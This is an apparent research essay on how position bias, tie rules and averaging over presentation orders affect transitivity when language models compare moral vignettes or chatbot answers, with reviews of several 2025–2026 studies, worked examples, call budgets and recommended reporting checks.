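Of the four combinations that didn't change, two are rankings, both from GPT-5.2, and two are violations. At the second severity level, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both failed on the triad of authority, emotional care and loyalty, and on no other triad, in both orders. The vignettes show a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying publicly that he would never buy an American product. If the cycle runs in the same direction in both orders, neither averaging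 nor filtering would remove it, which makes this triad the study's best candidate for a cycle in the preferences themselves. If the cycle changes direction, that would suggest an effect of slot position instead.

### Two kinds of pooling in one average

Four of the five averages are transitive, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. GPT-5.2 and Gemini share the same complete ranking: physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact, because the averaged rankings suggest a stable hierarchy that most individual sets lack. For example, none of Gemini's 12 sets fits random utility, but their average does.

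They also write that the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones. This is true for DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, but in their own list, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth severity level in both orders.

A transitive average doesn't establish that any single set of choices is transitive. But "artifact" could refer to two different effects, because the average pools over both presentation orders and vignettes. Pooling over orders combines two answers to the same question, and any difference between them is an error that averaging is supposed to cancel. Pooling over vignettes with different severity levels combines answers to different questions. For physical care, the vignette is about trapping stray cats at the first level and hitting a sleepy student's hand with a ruler at the sixth. A model could reasonably rank trapping the cats above graffiti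 on a courthouse and hitting the student below refusing to stand for a judge, in which case the average would describe neither judgment.

Pooling over vignettes can also introduce a ranking that comes from the vignettes themselves. The study's human severity ratings, averaged over the six levels, run from 3.15 for physical care to 2.10 for loyalty on a five-point scale. Their order agrees with GPT-5.2's and Gemini's averaged ranking on 18 of 21 pairs. The averages therefore probably contain a real signal, since leftover noise would not match human ratings this well. But they can't show whether the models care more about physical care as a principle or merely recognized that its vignettes were more severe. Wasson and colleagues advise caution about the rankings for this reason.

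In contrast, averaging made Llama 4's judgments less transitive. Four of its sets were weakly transitive, and none of the others had more than 5 cyclic triads. Its average has 11 cyclic triads out of 35, more than the 8.75 expected from coin tosses. A likely explanation is that opposite slot effects cancelled and left many averages so close to one half that small differences decided the winner. Confirming this would require the probabilities, not just the published rankings.

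Those probabilities are public. Wasson and colleagues posted all 60 sets along with the raw output of each model, so anyone can separate the two kinds of pooling:

- Average the two orders within each severity level and test the resulting 30 sets. If most pass, slot effects caused most of the violations.
- Average the six levels within each order and test the resulting 10 sets. If these pass as often as the full averages did, pooling over vignettes was enough to produce the transitivity.
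- Repeat the first analysis with averaged log-odds. If b is constant, this removes the slot effect without pulling probabilities toward one half, so a set that fits random utility only with averaged probabilities may owe its pass to the flattening.

The published rankings are enough to answer part of the first analysis. For all five GPT-5.2 levels in the table above and DeepSeek's third, fourth and fifth, the only pairs that changed winner are neighbors in the ranking, and no two of these pairs share an item. Any outcome for such pairs still gives a ranking, so averaging over orders is certain to leave the choices weakly transitive in these eight cases. The result for Gemini, Grok and Llama 4 is still unknown, because nearly all their winners depend on which order had the larger effect.

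### Ties as violations

Studies of chatbot judges often count contradictions involving ties together with cycles, which makes the choice of aggregation rule matter even more. Three items form three pairs, and if each pair can be a win, a loss or a tie, there are 27 possible patterns. Thirteen of them fit a ranking that allows ties. Of the 14 that do not, two are cycles and 12 are contradictions involving ties.

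A judge can therefore produce many violations while holding a perfect ranking. Suppose each pair flips independently with probability t, flips count as ties, and all other verdicts are correct. A triad fails if exactly two of its pairs tie, or if only the top and bottom options tie:

share of triads that fail = 3t²(1−t) + t(1−t)².

If pairs whose verdict flips with presentation order are scored as ties, the share of triples that violate transitivity is 11% when 10% of pairs flip, peaks at 53% when about 60% flip, and falls to zero when all of them flip. These figures assume that every pair is equally likely to flip. Real flips are concentrated among closely matched pairs, so the actual figures will differ, but a judge with more order bias can still have fewer violations.

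In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three chatbots' answers to each of 805 instructions. They asked about each pair twice in each order, averaged the four probabilities, and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. They repeated this for four trios of chatbots, some far apart in quality and some close, and also published the counts without the tie range.

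| Trio of chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo, with band | GPT-4-Turbo, no band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gaps large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large gap, then small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small gap, then large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Both gaps small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo looks far less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo when the tie band is applied, but most of the apparent difference comes from the band, which is only 0.05 wide. Without it, both judges have few violations, and GPT-3.5-Turbo has fewer in two of the four rows. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly chose by slot, so its averages cluster near one half, where the band turns many of them into ties.

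The small leanings that remain in those averages produce surprisingly few cycles, given that coin tosses would produce one in 25% of triads. Xu and colleagues suspect other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers. That would explain the pattern, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would be ranking answers by length and would never produce a cycle.

The second measure needs no band and compares each win probability with the one that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other two pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo's deviation was about 0.26 in every trio, against 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, seems less coherent on this measure, but the measure penalizes any departure from Bradley–Terry, even when the judgments are perfectly transitive.

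### Switching positions or drawing them at random

Xu and colleagues also compared averaging over both orders with using a random order for each pair. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging reduced violations by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction in the trio of similar chatbots. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it slightly increased them. Both results use the tie band, which probably explains the increase. With a random order, GPT-3.5-Turbo's probabilities are near 0 or 1 and rarely count as ties, while averaging moves them into the band. The increase is therefore weak evidence that averaging harms a strongly biased judge.

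The researchers then asked whether position bias accounts for all the violations. They separated out the instructions on which all three pairs kept the same winner when the order was swapped. With GPT-4-Turbo and the trio of similar chatbots, there were 217 such instructions, and one of them had a cycle. The other 588 had 67 violations with the band and 22 without it.

Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause. One cycle in 217 is weak evidence for that, though other prompts produced up to 10 in 181. The 22 violations on order-sensitive instructions may be better evidence. If a constant shift toward one slot were the only problem, averaging both orders would have given the correct winner on every pair and left no cycles. Those 22 must come from noise, a position bias that varies with the options, or truly cyclic preferences, which cannot be separated using the counts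 alone.

Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering raised the number of consistent instructions from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of violations, from 68 to 153 with the band and from 23 to 47 without it. This may be because reasoning pushes probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a pair whose verdict flips with the order averages almost exactly one half. Such a pair then counts as a tie with the band, while without the band a tiny difference decides the winner.

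When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 chatbots over all the instructions, none of the 1,140 possible trios formed a cycle. With one call per pair in a random order, at least one trio did: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. The first result used four calls and the second used one, so less noise may explain part of the improvement. As with the moral vignettes, the average over many questions was transitive even though there were violations on individual questions. The cycle rate of under 1% in *Utility Engineering* also comes from a model fitted to pooled orders.

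### Adding up the probabilities

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy for rules that turn flips into ties. Judges could answer "A", "B" or "tie" in each order. The baseline rule recorded any disagreement between the two orders as a tie. The alternative translated the labels back into responses, added up each outcome's probability over the two orders, and chose the outcome with the largest total.

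For example, suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.55 to response A, 0.15 to a tie and 0.30 to response B when A comes first, and 0.35, 0.15 and 0.50 when B comes first. The preferred response changes with the order, so the baseline records a tie. The alternative adds the probabilities from both orders, which gives 0.90 for A, 0.30 for a tie and 0.80 for B, so it picks A. Without a tie option, adding the probabilities is the same as averaging them.

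In the best-known result, with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of five-response groups with at least one violation fell from 15.22% to 4.40%. These are not rates per triad, since each group contains ten triads.

| Judge | Groups of four: baseline | Groups of four: summed | Groups of five: baseline | Groups of five: summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.42% | 8.07% | 54.69% | 17.76% |
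| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.26% | 3.79% | 37.03% | 8.46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.23% | 1.94% | 15.22% | 4.40% |
| GPT-4o | 11.70% | 2.83% | 24.33% | 6.01% |

A group of four contains four triads, so a rate of 7.23% means at least 1.8% of triads violated transitivity, and possibly more if violations cluster. After summing, the minimum is about 0.5%. These minimums are closer to Xu and colleagues' figures than the headline rates are. *TrustJudge* reports a rate for single triads only in a separate test with prompts about factuality, coherence and helpfulness, where the same judge's rate fell from 18.29% to 5.48%.

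Most of the baseline's violations were tie contradictions. A rule that seldom returns a tie will remove most of these violations whether or not it picks the right winner. In the example at the start of this section, breaking the two ties by coin toss would cut the chance of a violation from 100% to 25% without using any information about the violations.

Showing that the summed probabilities choose better than chance therefore requires separate evidence. Agreement with the reference verdicts rose from 72.06% to 78.91% for the smallest judge, but only from 80.42% to 81.61% for Llama-3.1-70B. A tie doesn't count as agreement when the reference verdict has a winner, so this measure favors rules that produce fewer ties.

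### Averaging before the verdict or after it

The study of judgment distributions by Wang and colleagues is a fairer test because it gives a tie half a point, the average score for a random guess. With reasoning and a tie option, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.7% on RewardBench when the researchers took a verdict from each order and then combined the verdicts. It scored 73.1% when they averaged the distributions from the two orders and took the most likely verdict from the result. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 88.1% to 88.4%.

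The timing also affected transitivity. Here the researchers removed the tie option from the prompt, so any ties came from flips. The percentages are shares of individual triads of MT-Bench responses, and tie contradictions count as violations.

| Judge | Reasoning: verdicts first | Reasoning: average first | No reasoning: verdicts first | No reasoning: average first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
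| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.4% | 4.0% | 21.8% | 2.3% |

Together with the accuracy results, this is better evidence than *TrustJudge* provides that averaging can recover a preference as well as remove ties. But naming a winner on every doubtful pair is overconfident, and Llama's mean squared error on RewardBench rose from 0.240 to 0.265 even as its accuracy improved. Keeping the averaged probability instead of turning it into a verdict gave nearly the same accuracy with an error of 0.222.

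A rule can also create cycles when the judge never compares anything. Suppose a judge scores three texts separately from 1 to 9 and is unsure of each score, with three equally likely values:

- A scores 2, 4 or 9.
- B scores 1, 6 or 8.
- C scores 3, 5 or 7.

If the winner is the text more likely to draw the higher score, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. If the winner is the text with the higher average score, all three tie at 5. Comparing averages can never produce a cycle, because each text has a single average. When Wang and colleagues applied the first rule to real scores, at most 0.6% of triads were intransitive, so cycles are a minor problem in practice.

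### Fitted strengths always give a ranking

Many researchers fit a Bradley–Terry model to the averaged answers instead of checking triads for cycles. The model gives each option one number, so its ranking can't contain a cycle even if the averaged answers do. The ranking therefore can't show whether the judge was transitive.

The fit still depends on how the researcher enters the answers. *Who can we trust?* distinguishes hard fits, which use only the winner of each pair, from soft fits, which use the probabilities. Both are done after averaging the two orders. When every pair appears equally often, a hard fit ranks options by their number of wins, and a soft fit ranks them by the sum of their probabilities.

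The hard and soft fits can disagree even when the choices pass every test except the one at 0.9. Suppose A beats B and C with probability 0.6 each, and B beats C with probability 0.99. These choices are weakly transitive, with A on top, and they satisfy the triangle inequality. The hard fit also puts A first, with two wins. In the soft fit, A's win probabilities add up to 1.20 and B's to 1.39, so B comes first even though A beats it.

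A soft fit can rank items better than a hard fit when a cycle is shallow. In the last row of this section's first table, A, B and C each win once, so a hard fit rates them equally. Their win probabilities add up to 1.20, 1.00 and 0.80, so a soft fit ranks them correctly.

*Who can we trust?* attributes the difference between soft and hard fits to how consistent the probabilities are. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, both fits give the same ranking. If they conflict, a soft fit has to reconcile them, and one overconfident answer can distort the result. A hard fit ignores the size of each preference, which explains why it sometimes matches human rankings better for a single judge.

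Xu and colleagues' comparison slightly favors the soft fit instead. Their soft fit of the 20 chatbots had a Kendall correlation of 68.4% with human rankings, compared with 66.3% for the hard fit and 67.4% for a fit with the tie band. With 190 pairs of chatbots, the gap between the soft and hard fits amounts to two pairs, which is too small to show which is better.

With several judges, a soft fit to all their answers is equivalent to averaging the judges' probabilities first, so an erratic judge counts as much as a careful one. *Who can we trust?* proposes giving each judge its own parameter for how strongly its probabilities respond to differences in strength between items, and estimating these parameters together with the ranking. The method needed no human labels and beat plain averaging. The estimated parameters also correlated strongly with how rarely each judge's averaged preferences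 formed cycles.

That correlation is a reason for caution in moral rankings, because a judge with few cycles is applying some ranking consistently, but it could be ranking by length or vividness as easily as by wrongness. A method that gives more weight to consistent judges would also give more weight to one that consistently ranks by length or vividness.

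## Planning the calls and checking what the correction missed

Corrections that need fewer calls rely on stronger assumptions about the bias. The table shows how many calls each design needs for 126 moral pairs, the number in Wasson and colleagues' study. It assumes the provider exposes the answer probabilities, so one call per prompt is enough.

| Design | Calls | What it assumes about the bias |
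|---|---|---|
| One order, slots assigned at random, batch average subtracted | 126 | The same on every pair |
| One order plus three content-free prompts | 129 | The same with and without content |
| One order plus 13 pairs repeated in the other order | 139 | The same on every pair |
| Both orders | 252 | The same whichever act comes first |
| "Equally wrong" as a third option, three cyclic orders | 378 | Unaffected by which option follows which |
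| "Equally wrong" as a third option, all six orders | 756 | The same whichever option is in a slot |
| Polarity ("worse" or "less wrong"), labels and order all crossed | 1,008 | The same for "worse" and "less wrong" |

Going from 139 calls to 252 is the best value here, because the researcher no longer has to assume that every pair has the same bias. With one-sentence vignettes the extra calls cost very little, so the sampling and calibration methods make sense mainly for studies with many thousands of pairs. Keeping "equally wrong" last and swapping only the two acts also takes 252 calls.

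### When the provider hides the probabilities

Many reasoning configurations don't expose token probabilities. Even if they did, the probability of the final label would depend on the reasoning the model had just written, which might differ in another run. The researcher therefore has to sample complete answers and count how often each label appears.

When a share of n answers is near one half, its standard error is 0.5/√n. Telling 0.55 from 0.50 at two standard errors requires a standard error of 0.025, which takes 400 answers per pair, or 50,400 calls for 126 pairs. Even then, a pair with a true probability of 0.55 would pass the test only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% takes about 785 answers. More lopsided pairs need far fewer answers, with 100 enough for a probability of 0.60, 25 for 0.70 and 7 for 0.90.

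Sampling also changes which corrections are worth using. A researcher who needs 400 answers per pair can collect 200 in each order without needing more answers, and the standard error of the average is still at most 0.025. The same 400 answers can also cover the full crossing of polarity, labels and order, with 50 answers to each of the eight prompts.

### Stopping early on easy pairs

Lopsided pairs need so few answers that using a fixed number per pair wastes calls. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) ask about a pair in both orders and stop if one option has more votes. If the votes are level, they ask in both orders again, and they call the pair a tie if it is still level after 12 rounds (24 calls).

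The tests covered three unnamed models, judging search results and pairs of chatbot answers. The rule needed between 3.1 and 4.8 calls per pair in five of the six combinations of model and task, and 9.4 in the sixth. On average it used 81% fewer calls than a majority vote over all 24 and matched that vote's accuracy.

It works because, for most pairs, the models were nearly deterministic in at least one order. When the slot bias and the model's preference favor the same option, the answer hardly varies. Only 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, had answers that varied in both orders.

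Close moral comparisons by a model that reasons differently each time may not behave like this. The rule stops at the first round in which both orders pick the same option, so a single round decides the winner, as in swap filtering. If the options differ in strength by 0.3 and there is no limit on rounds, the weaker option wins 35% of the time. With 24 answers from an unbiased judge, the weaker option would win a majority only about 17% of the time.

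Requiring a bigger lead before stopping reduces errors. If the researcher stops only when one option is eight votes ahead, the weaker option wins 8% of the time. With an unbiased judge, reaching that lead takes about 45 calls on average, while a fixed number of calls would have to be about 84 for the same accuracy. However, the vote share at stopping exaggerates the preference, so it shouldn't be used in a Bradley–Terry fit.

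A second version of the method asks the model how confident it is and stops sooner on pairs that look hopeless. Vardasbi and colleagues report a saving of 87% with slightly lower accuracy. I doubt the extra saving, because the method first needs all 24 calls on a tenth of the pairs to calibrate the stated confidence, which brings the average to at least 4.2 calls per pair. Five of the six reported averages are below 3, so they can't include those calls.

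The same data also show a problem with the 139-call design. On one set of chatbot answers, one model was consistent on 37% of pairs, favored the first answer on 30% and favored the second on 33%. A single estimate of b would correct almost nothing here, as with GPT-OSS-120b.

### Nine strategies on the same judges

In a second paper, *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine strategies, including an uncorrected baseline, on five models from 2024 and 2025. Asking in both orders, with flips scored as ties, doubles the calls. Having the judge reason step by step or score five criteria first still takes one call but lengthens the answer. The "combined" strategy asks for criteria and reasoning in both orders. Taking a majority vote over three samples triples the calls.

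The next table shows percentage agreement with the reference verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs and about 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse response has superficially appealing qualities.

| Judge | MT-Bench: baseline | MT-Bench: swap | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: baseline | LLMBar: swap | LLMBar: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
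| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 |

Swapping helped every judge on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar, and Soumik advises against it on benchmarks like LLMBar. But the scoring explains much of the difference, because a tie counts as correct only if the reference verdict is also a tie. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while four of the five judges called only 3% or 4% ties when they saw a single order, so a rule that produces more ties can score higher there. On LLMBar one response is always better, so every tie is an error. The losses are a reason not to turn flips into ties when a tie can't be correct, but they aren't evidence against averaging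 the probabilities, which Soumik didn't test.

Soumik also calls position bias negligible in these models, at 0.04 or less on a scale from −1 to 1. That figure comes from pairs of identical responses, where the judge could answer "tie". On the real MT-Bench pairs, the swap raised GPT-4o's ties from 14 to 83, so the order must have changed its verdict on at least 17% of the pairs.

Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy had the best result, 71.0%, at about $0.001 per evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about $0.015. The difference is only six pairs, so the two judges did about equally well, but Flash cost a fifteenth as much. At those prices, the 50,400 sampled answers for the moral study would cost roughly $25 with Flash and $380 with Claude. A newer model that reasons at length would cost more.

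*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) looks at two other interventions: warning the judge in the prompt about the bias, and having it review its first verdict for bias before deciding again. The measure for position bias is the share of pairs with the same result in both orders, so checking whether a warning works still requires judging each pair in both orders.

### One answer, several pulls

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be responding to the form of the question rather than its content. The most thorough study of this in moral judgment is *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026). It used 20 dilemmas about subjects such as assisted dying, redistribution and sacrificing some people to save others. In each, one course of action does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good, and the other keeps the rule. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and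 Gemini families, in 23 configurations, answered 1.35 million prompts.

A consistent model that approves of an action should deny that it opposes it. Models often answer "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. To separate this from their moral views, Huang compares two versions of a question. In one, some feature of the answer format, such as the word "yes", goes with the greater-good course. In the other, it goes with the rule-keeping course. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of choosing the greater-good course in the two versions, then

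stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1;

pull of the feature = p₊ − p₋.

If the feature is the first slot, these are the earlier p₁ and p₂. The stance is their average rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so it flattens preferences as the average does.

A second comparison, with "yes" and "no" printed in the opposite order, separates the pull toward a word from the pull toward a position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the total pull was −0.91 when "yes" came first and about −0.48 when "no" came first. Half the sum, −0.70, is the pull toward the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, is the pull toward the answer printed last.

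These two questions can't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for affirming. Huang therefore also used neutral labels, telling the model to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse. Combining the approve and oppose questions with both label assignments and both printed orders takes eight prompts. The answers give separate estimates of stance, label pull, position pull and what Huang calls verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative answer regardless of the question or the answer's label.

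| Configuration | Apparent pull, "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment, A/B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Sonnet 4.5, 8,000-token budget | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Sonnet 4.6, maximum | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Opus 5, no reasoning | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
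| Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, low | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, high | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.07 | +0.22 |

Sonnet 4.5 has the largest apparent bias of all 23 configurations, and almost all of it comes from the word and its position on the page. GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary check, but with neutral labels it gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, while a consistent model would give it half the time. This held with five pairs of labels at all three levels of reasoning.

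The Sonnet 4.5 figures are less secure than the size of the study suggests. Many of the model's answers were unreadable under the fixed decoding rule, and its verdict attachment figure is based on only 11 dilemmas. Huang's main results cover 18 dilemmas because two others, about veterinary care, triggered refusals. Repeating a prompt makes each dilemma's result more precise but doesn't add dilemmas. For the moral pairs too, after a point, money is better spent on new vignettes than on more answers about the old ones.

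### Why balancing a yes/no question misses it

Printing "no" before "yes" on half the prompts cancels the position pull. It can't separate the pull toward the word from the pull toward affirming, because "yes" is the affirmative answer in every prompt. A researcher who compares "approve" with "oppose" therefore sees only their sum. If a model leans toward affirming by 0.42 and toward the word "no" by 0.45, the sum is −0.03, and the model looks unbiased.

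I am not convinced that this happened with Luna. Its answers didn't lean toward the negative word when the labels were Chinese words for yes and no (a pull of +0.02) or "I do" and "I do not" (+0.29 toward "I do"). The coded answers themselves may instead bring out the attachment. If so, it would have a large effect on studies that use A/B codes but little effect on those that use plain yes/no answers.

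The wording of the reversed question also matters. Huang's main experiment changes only one word, "approve" to "oppose", while a follow-up rewrites the whole question around the opposite action. With the full rewrite, Luna's attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with A/B labels, from +0.39 to +0.13 with plus and minus signs, and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numbers. None of the three lower figures is clearly different from zero. A pull of −0.29 toward "no" also appeared, where there had been almost none. Huang therefore limits the headline figure to the one-word reversal.

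A small average pull can also mean that the dilemmas were too easy. With a b of 1.0, the probabilities for a pair with a gap of 3 are 0.982 and 0.881, a pull of only 0.10. Huang handles this by having each model rate the two courses separately on numerical scales. The difference in ratings, θ, then goes into the formula

p₊ or p₋ = σ((θ ± m)/s).

Here m is the shift caused by the feature, and s is how gradually the choice changes as θ changes. In the notation used so far, m/s is b and θ/s is the gap. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had an estimated m near zero, and 17 of its 18 dilemmas were close calls, so a bias had plenty of opportunity to show. Gemini 3 Flash had only three close calls, and in the fit its small average pulls come from two larger ones in opposite directions, with a b of −1.2 for the word and +0.4 for position. Opus 5's choices at maximum reasoning were too decisive to tell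 whether it had a bias.

### Does "which is worse?" have the same problem?

Verdict attachment in Huang's sense can't arise when a question asks which of two acts is worse, because both labels name an act and neither is an affirmative answer. It could arise if the question were "Is situation 1 worse than situation 2?" For the which-is-worse question, the nearest equivalent is a bias toward one act that has nothing to do with its wrongness. For example, a model might pick the more vivid vignette whether the question asks for the worse act or the less wrong one.

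Swapping the order of the two acts doesn't distinguish such a pull from a real preference, and a transitivity test can miss it too. Reversing the question exposes it, because a model that picks the same act when asked which is worse and when asked which is less wrong has contradicted itself.

Reversing the question also corrects the earlier example, in which averaging both orders put A ahead by 0.1 although B was actually worse by 0.3. When the question is which act is less wrong, the unbiased log-odds for A are +0.3, and the same error of 0.4 raises them to 0.7. Subtracting 0.7 from 0.1 and halving the result gives −0.3, the correct gap. This works only if the error toward A is the same under both questions, and Huang's follow-up is a reason to try more than one reversed wording, such as "less wrong" and "more acceptable".

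Four of the eight prompts are enough if the pulls simply add up on the log-odds scale:

- "Which is worse?" with the usual numbering, in both orders.
- "Which is less wrong?" with the labels exchanged, in both orders.

The four log-odds of picking A separate the gap, the slot pull, the label pull and the pull toward A itself. That takes 504 calls instead of 1,008. The full set is still needed to check, for example, whether the slot pull changes when the question is reversed.

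### Reasoning and free-text answers

Reasoning reduced the large surface biases in Huang's data but didn't remove every kind. Sonnet 4.5's apparent pull shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the position pull but didn't change the word pull. Luna's apparent pull stayed flat while its verdict attachment fell by half, an improvement that a simple flip test would have missed. GPT-5.4-mini's apparent pull rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

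A model may not reason even when a setting requests it. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, and Sonnet 5 produced none on 99.1%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven reasoning tokens. A study that compares "reasoning" with "no reasoning" should report how many reasoning tokens the model used.

Huang also removed the answer code and had models in 21 configurations say in their own words what they would do. Two other models independently classified each answer as choosing one course, choosing the other or not committing. Both classifiers found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and never assigned opposite choices to the same answer. The classified answers correlated at about 0.87 with both the numerical ratings and the stance calculated from the balanced two-option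 questions.

This is good evidence that a second model can read a decision from free text, but weaker evidence that the decision is unbiased. For moral pairs, free-text answers remove the option labels, but order can still affect the judgment because one vignette has to come first. The researcher therefore needs to run both orders and add a classification call for every answer. If token probabilities are unavailable, this is only modest extra work, and the classifier can record "both are equally wrong" instead of forcing a choice.

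### Wording that a swap leaves alone

Both calls in a swap pair use the same instructions and the same wording of each story. If either affects the verdict, it does so in both orders, so averaging the two verdicts doesn't remove the effect.

The effect can be large. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, four models assigned blame in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the prompt did. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. (The retelling also dropped the forum's jargon, so point of view may not be the only cause.)

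Changing only the prompt had similar effects. On 100 unedited stories, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5%. Giving the model only the story, with no instructions, changed 55%. Part of that 55% is classification error, because the researchers had to sort free-form advice into five categories, and two people doing this agreed only 66% of the time. Huang's classifiers had a much easier task because they chose between only two courses of action.

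Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's figures for the structured prompts don't establish their conclusion that prompt structure matters more than anything else they varied. They chose the stories for that test so that four kinds of verdict were equally common. In the full data, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable, so the 22.8% would probably be lower on a typical mix of stories. Four reasoning models were also affected, with 19.4% of their verdicts changing in the same test.

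These were judgments of single stories. In a pairwise comparison, a change that makes both acts look worse by the same amount cancels out, so the effect on a ranking could be smaller. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) came closer to the pairwise case in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They had models choose between two actions in a short scenario and averaged the probabilities over both orders. Before some scenarios they added an irrelevant passage, such as a description of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. In ambiguous scenarios, this moved the averaged probability by a mean of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. By comparison, the gap of 0.3 between the invented violations A and B moves a probability only 7 points from one half.

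Averaging over orders didn't protect the result from the effect of added text. In clear-cut scenarios, unpleasant passages lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of the moral action by 30 points. Most of that drop seems to come from having any extra text, since unpleasant passages lowered the probability by at most 9 points compared with neutral ones. Three of the four models in the text experiments had only 3 or 4 billion parameters.

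### Checks to run and report

Someone who estimates b from a sample should test it on swap pairs outside the sample. After the correction, the flip rate should fall to the level of disagreement between identical prompts, and the remaining flips should be split about evenly between the two slots. If most of them now favor the opposite slot, the correction was too strong. The test needs a reasonable number of pairs, because with no flips in 13 held-out pairs, the true rate could still be 21%. With none in 42 it could still be 7%, and anyone who has to swap that many pairs may as well swap all 126.

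If every pair already appears in both orders, holding out pairs tests nothing, so useful checks change something else, such as the question or the labels. One check asks which act is less wrong for the 21 pairs at a single severity level, in both orders, which takes 42 calls. The result to report is the number of pairs in which the model picks the same act as both worse and less wrong. Another 42 calls can repeat those pairs with different labels, such as letters, or with the numbers swapped. With the original 252, the total is 336 calls, a third of the full crossing. If either check changes many winners, the full crossing is worth running.

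The answers should come from one period, with the two orders interleaved. Huang compared Sonnet 4.6 in June and August under the same model name and found that one measure of its order effect had roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while a measure of its yes/no bias was unchanged. The comparison used few prompts, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. Collecting one order in June and the other in August would have made that drift look like a preference.

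Unreadable answers should be counted separately for each order and label. In Huang's study, a strict parsing rule rejected about a third of Sonnet 4.6's yes/no answers at maximum reasoning, nearly always because the model had put the word in bold with a full stop. The share rejected varied with the model's stance and the version of the question, so the rejected answers weren't a random sample.

Comparing aggregation rules takes no further calls. The same 252 answers can be scored using each order alone, averaged probabilities, averaged log-odds, flips counted as ties, or flips dropped. For each rule, the report should give the ranking if there is one, the number of complete triads, and the cycles and tie contradictions separately. Concluding that a principle ranks first is much safer if it does so under every rule than if it does so only after averaging. Publishing p₁ and p₂ for every pair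 also lets readers try a rule the researcher left out.
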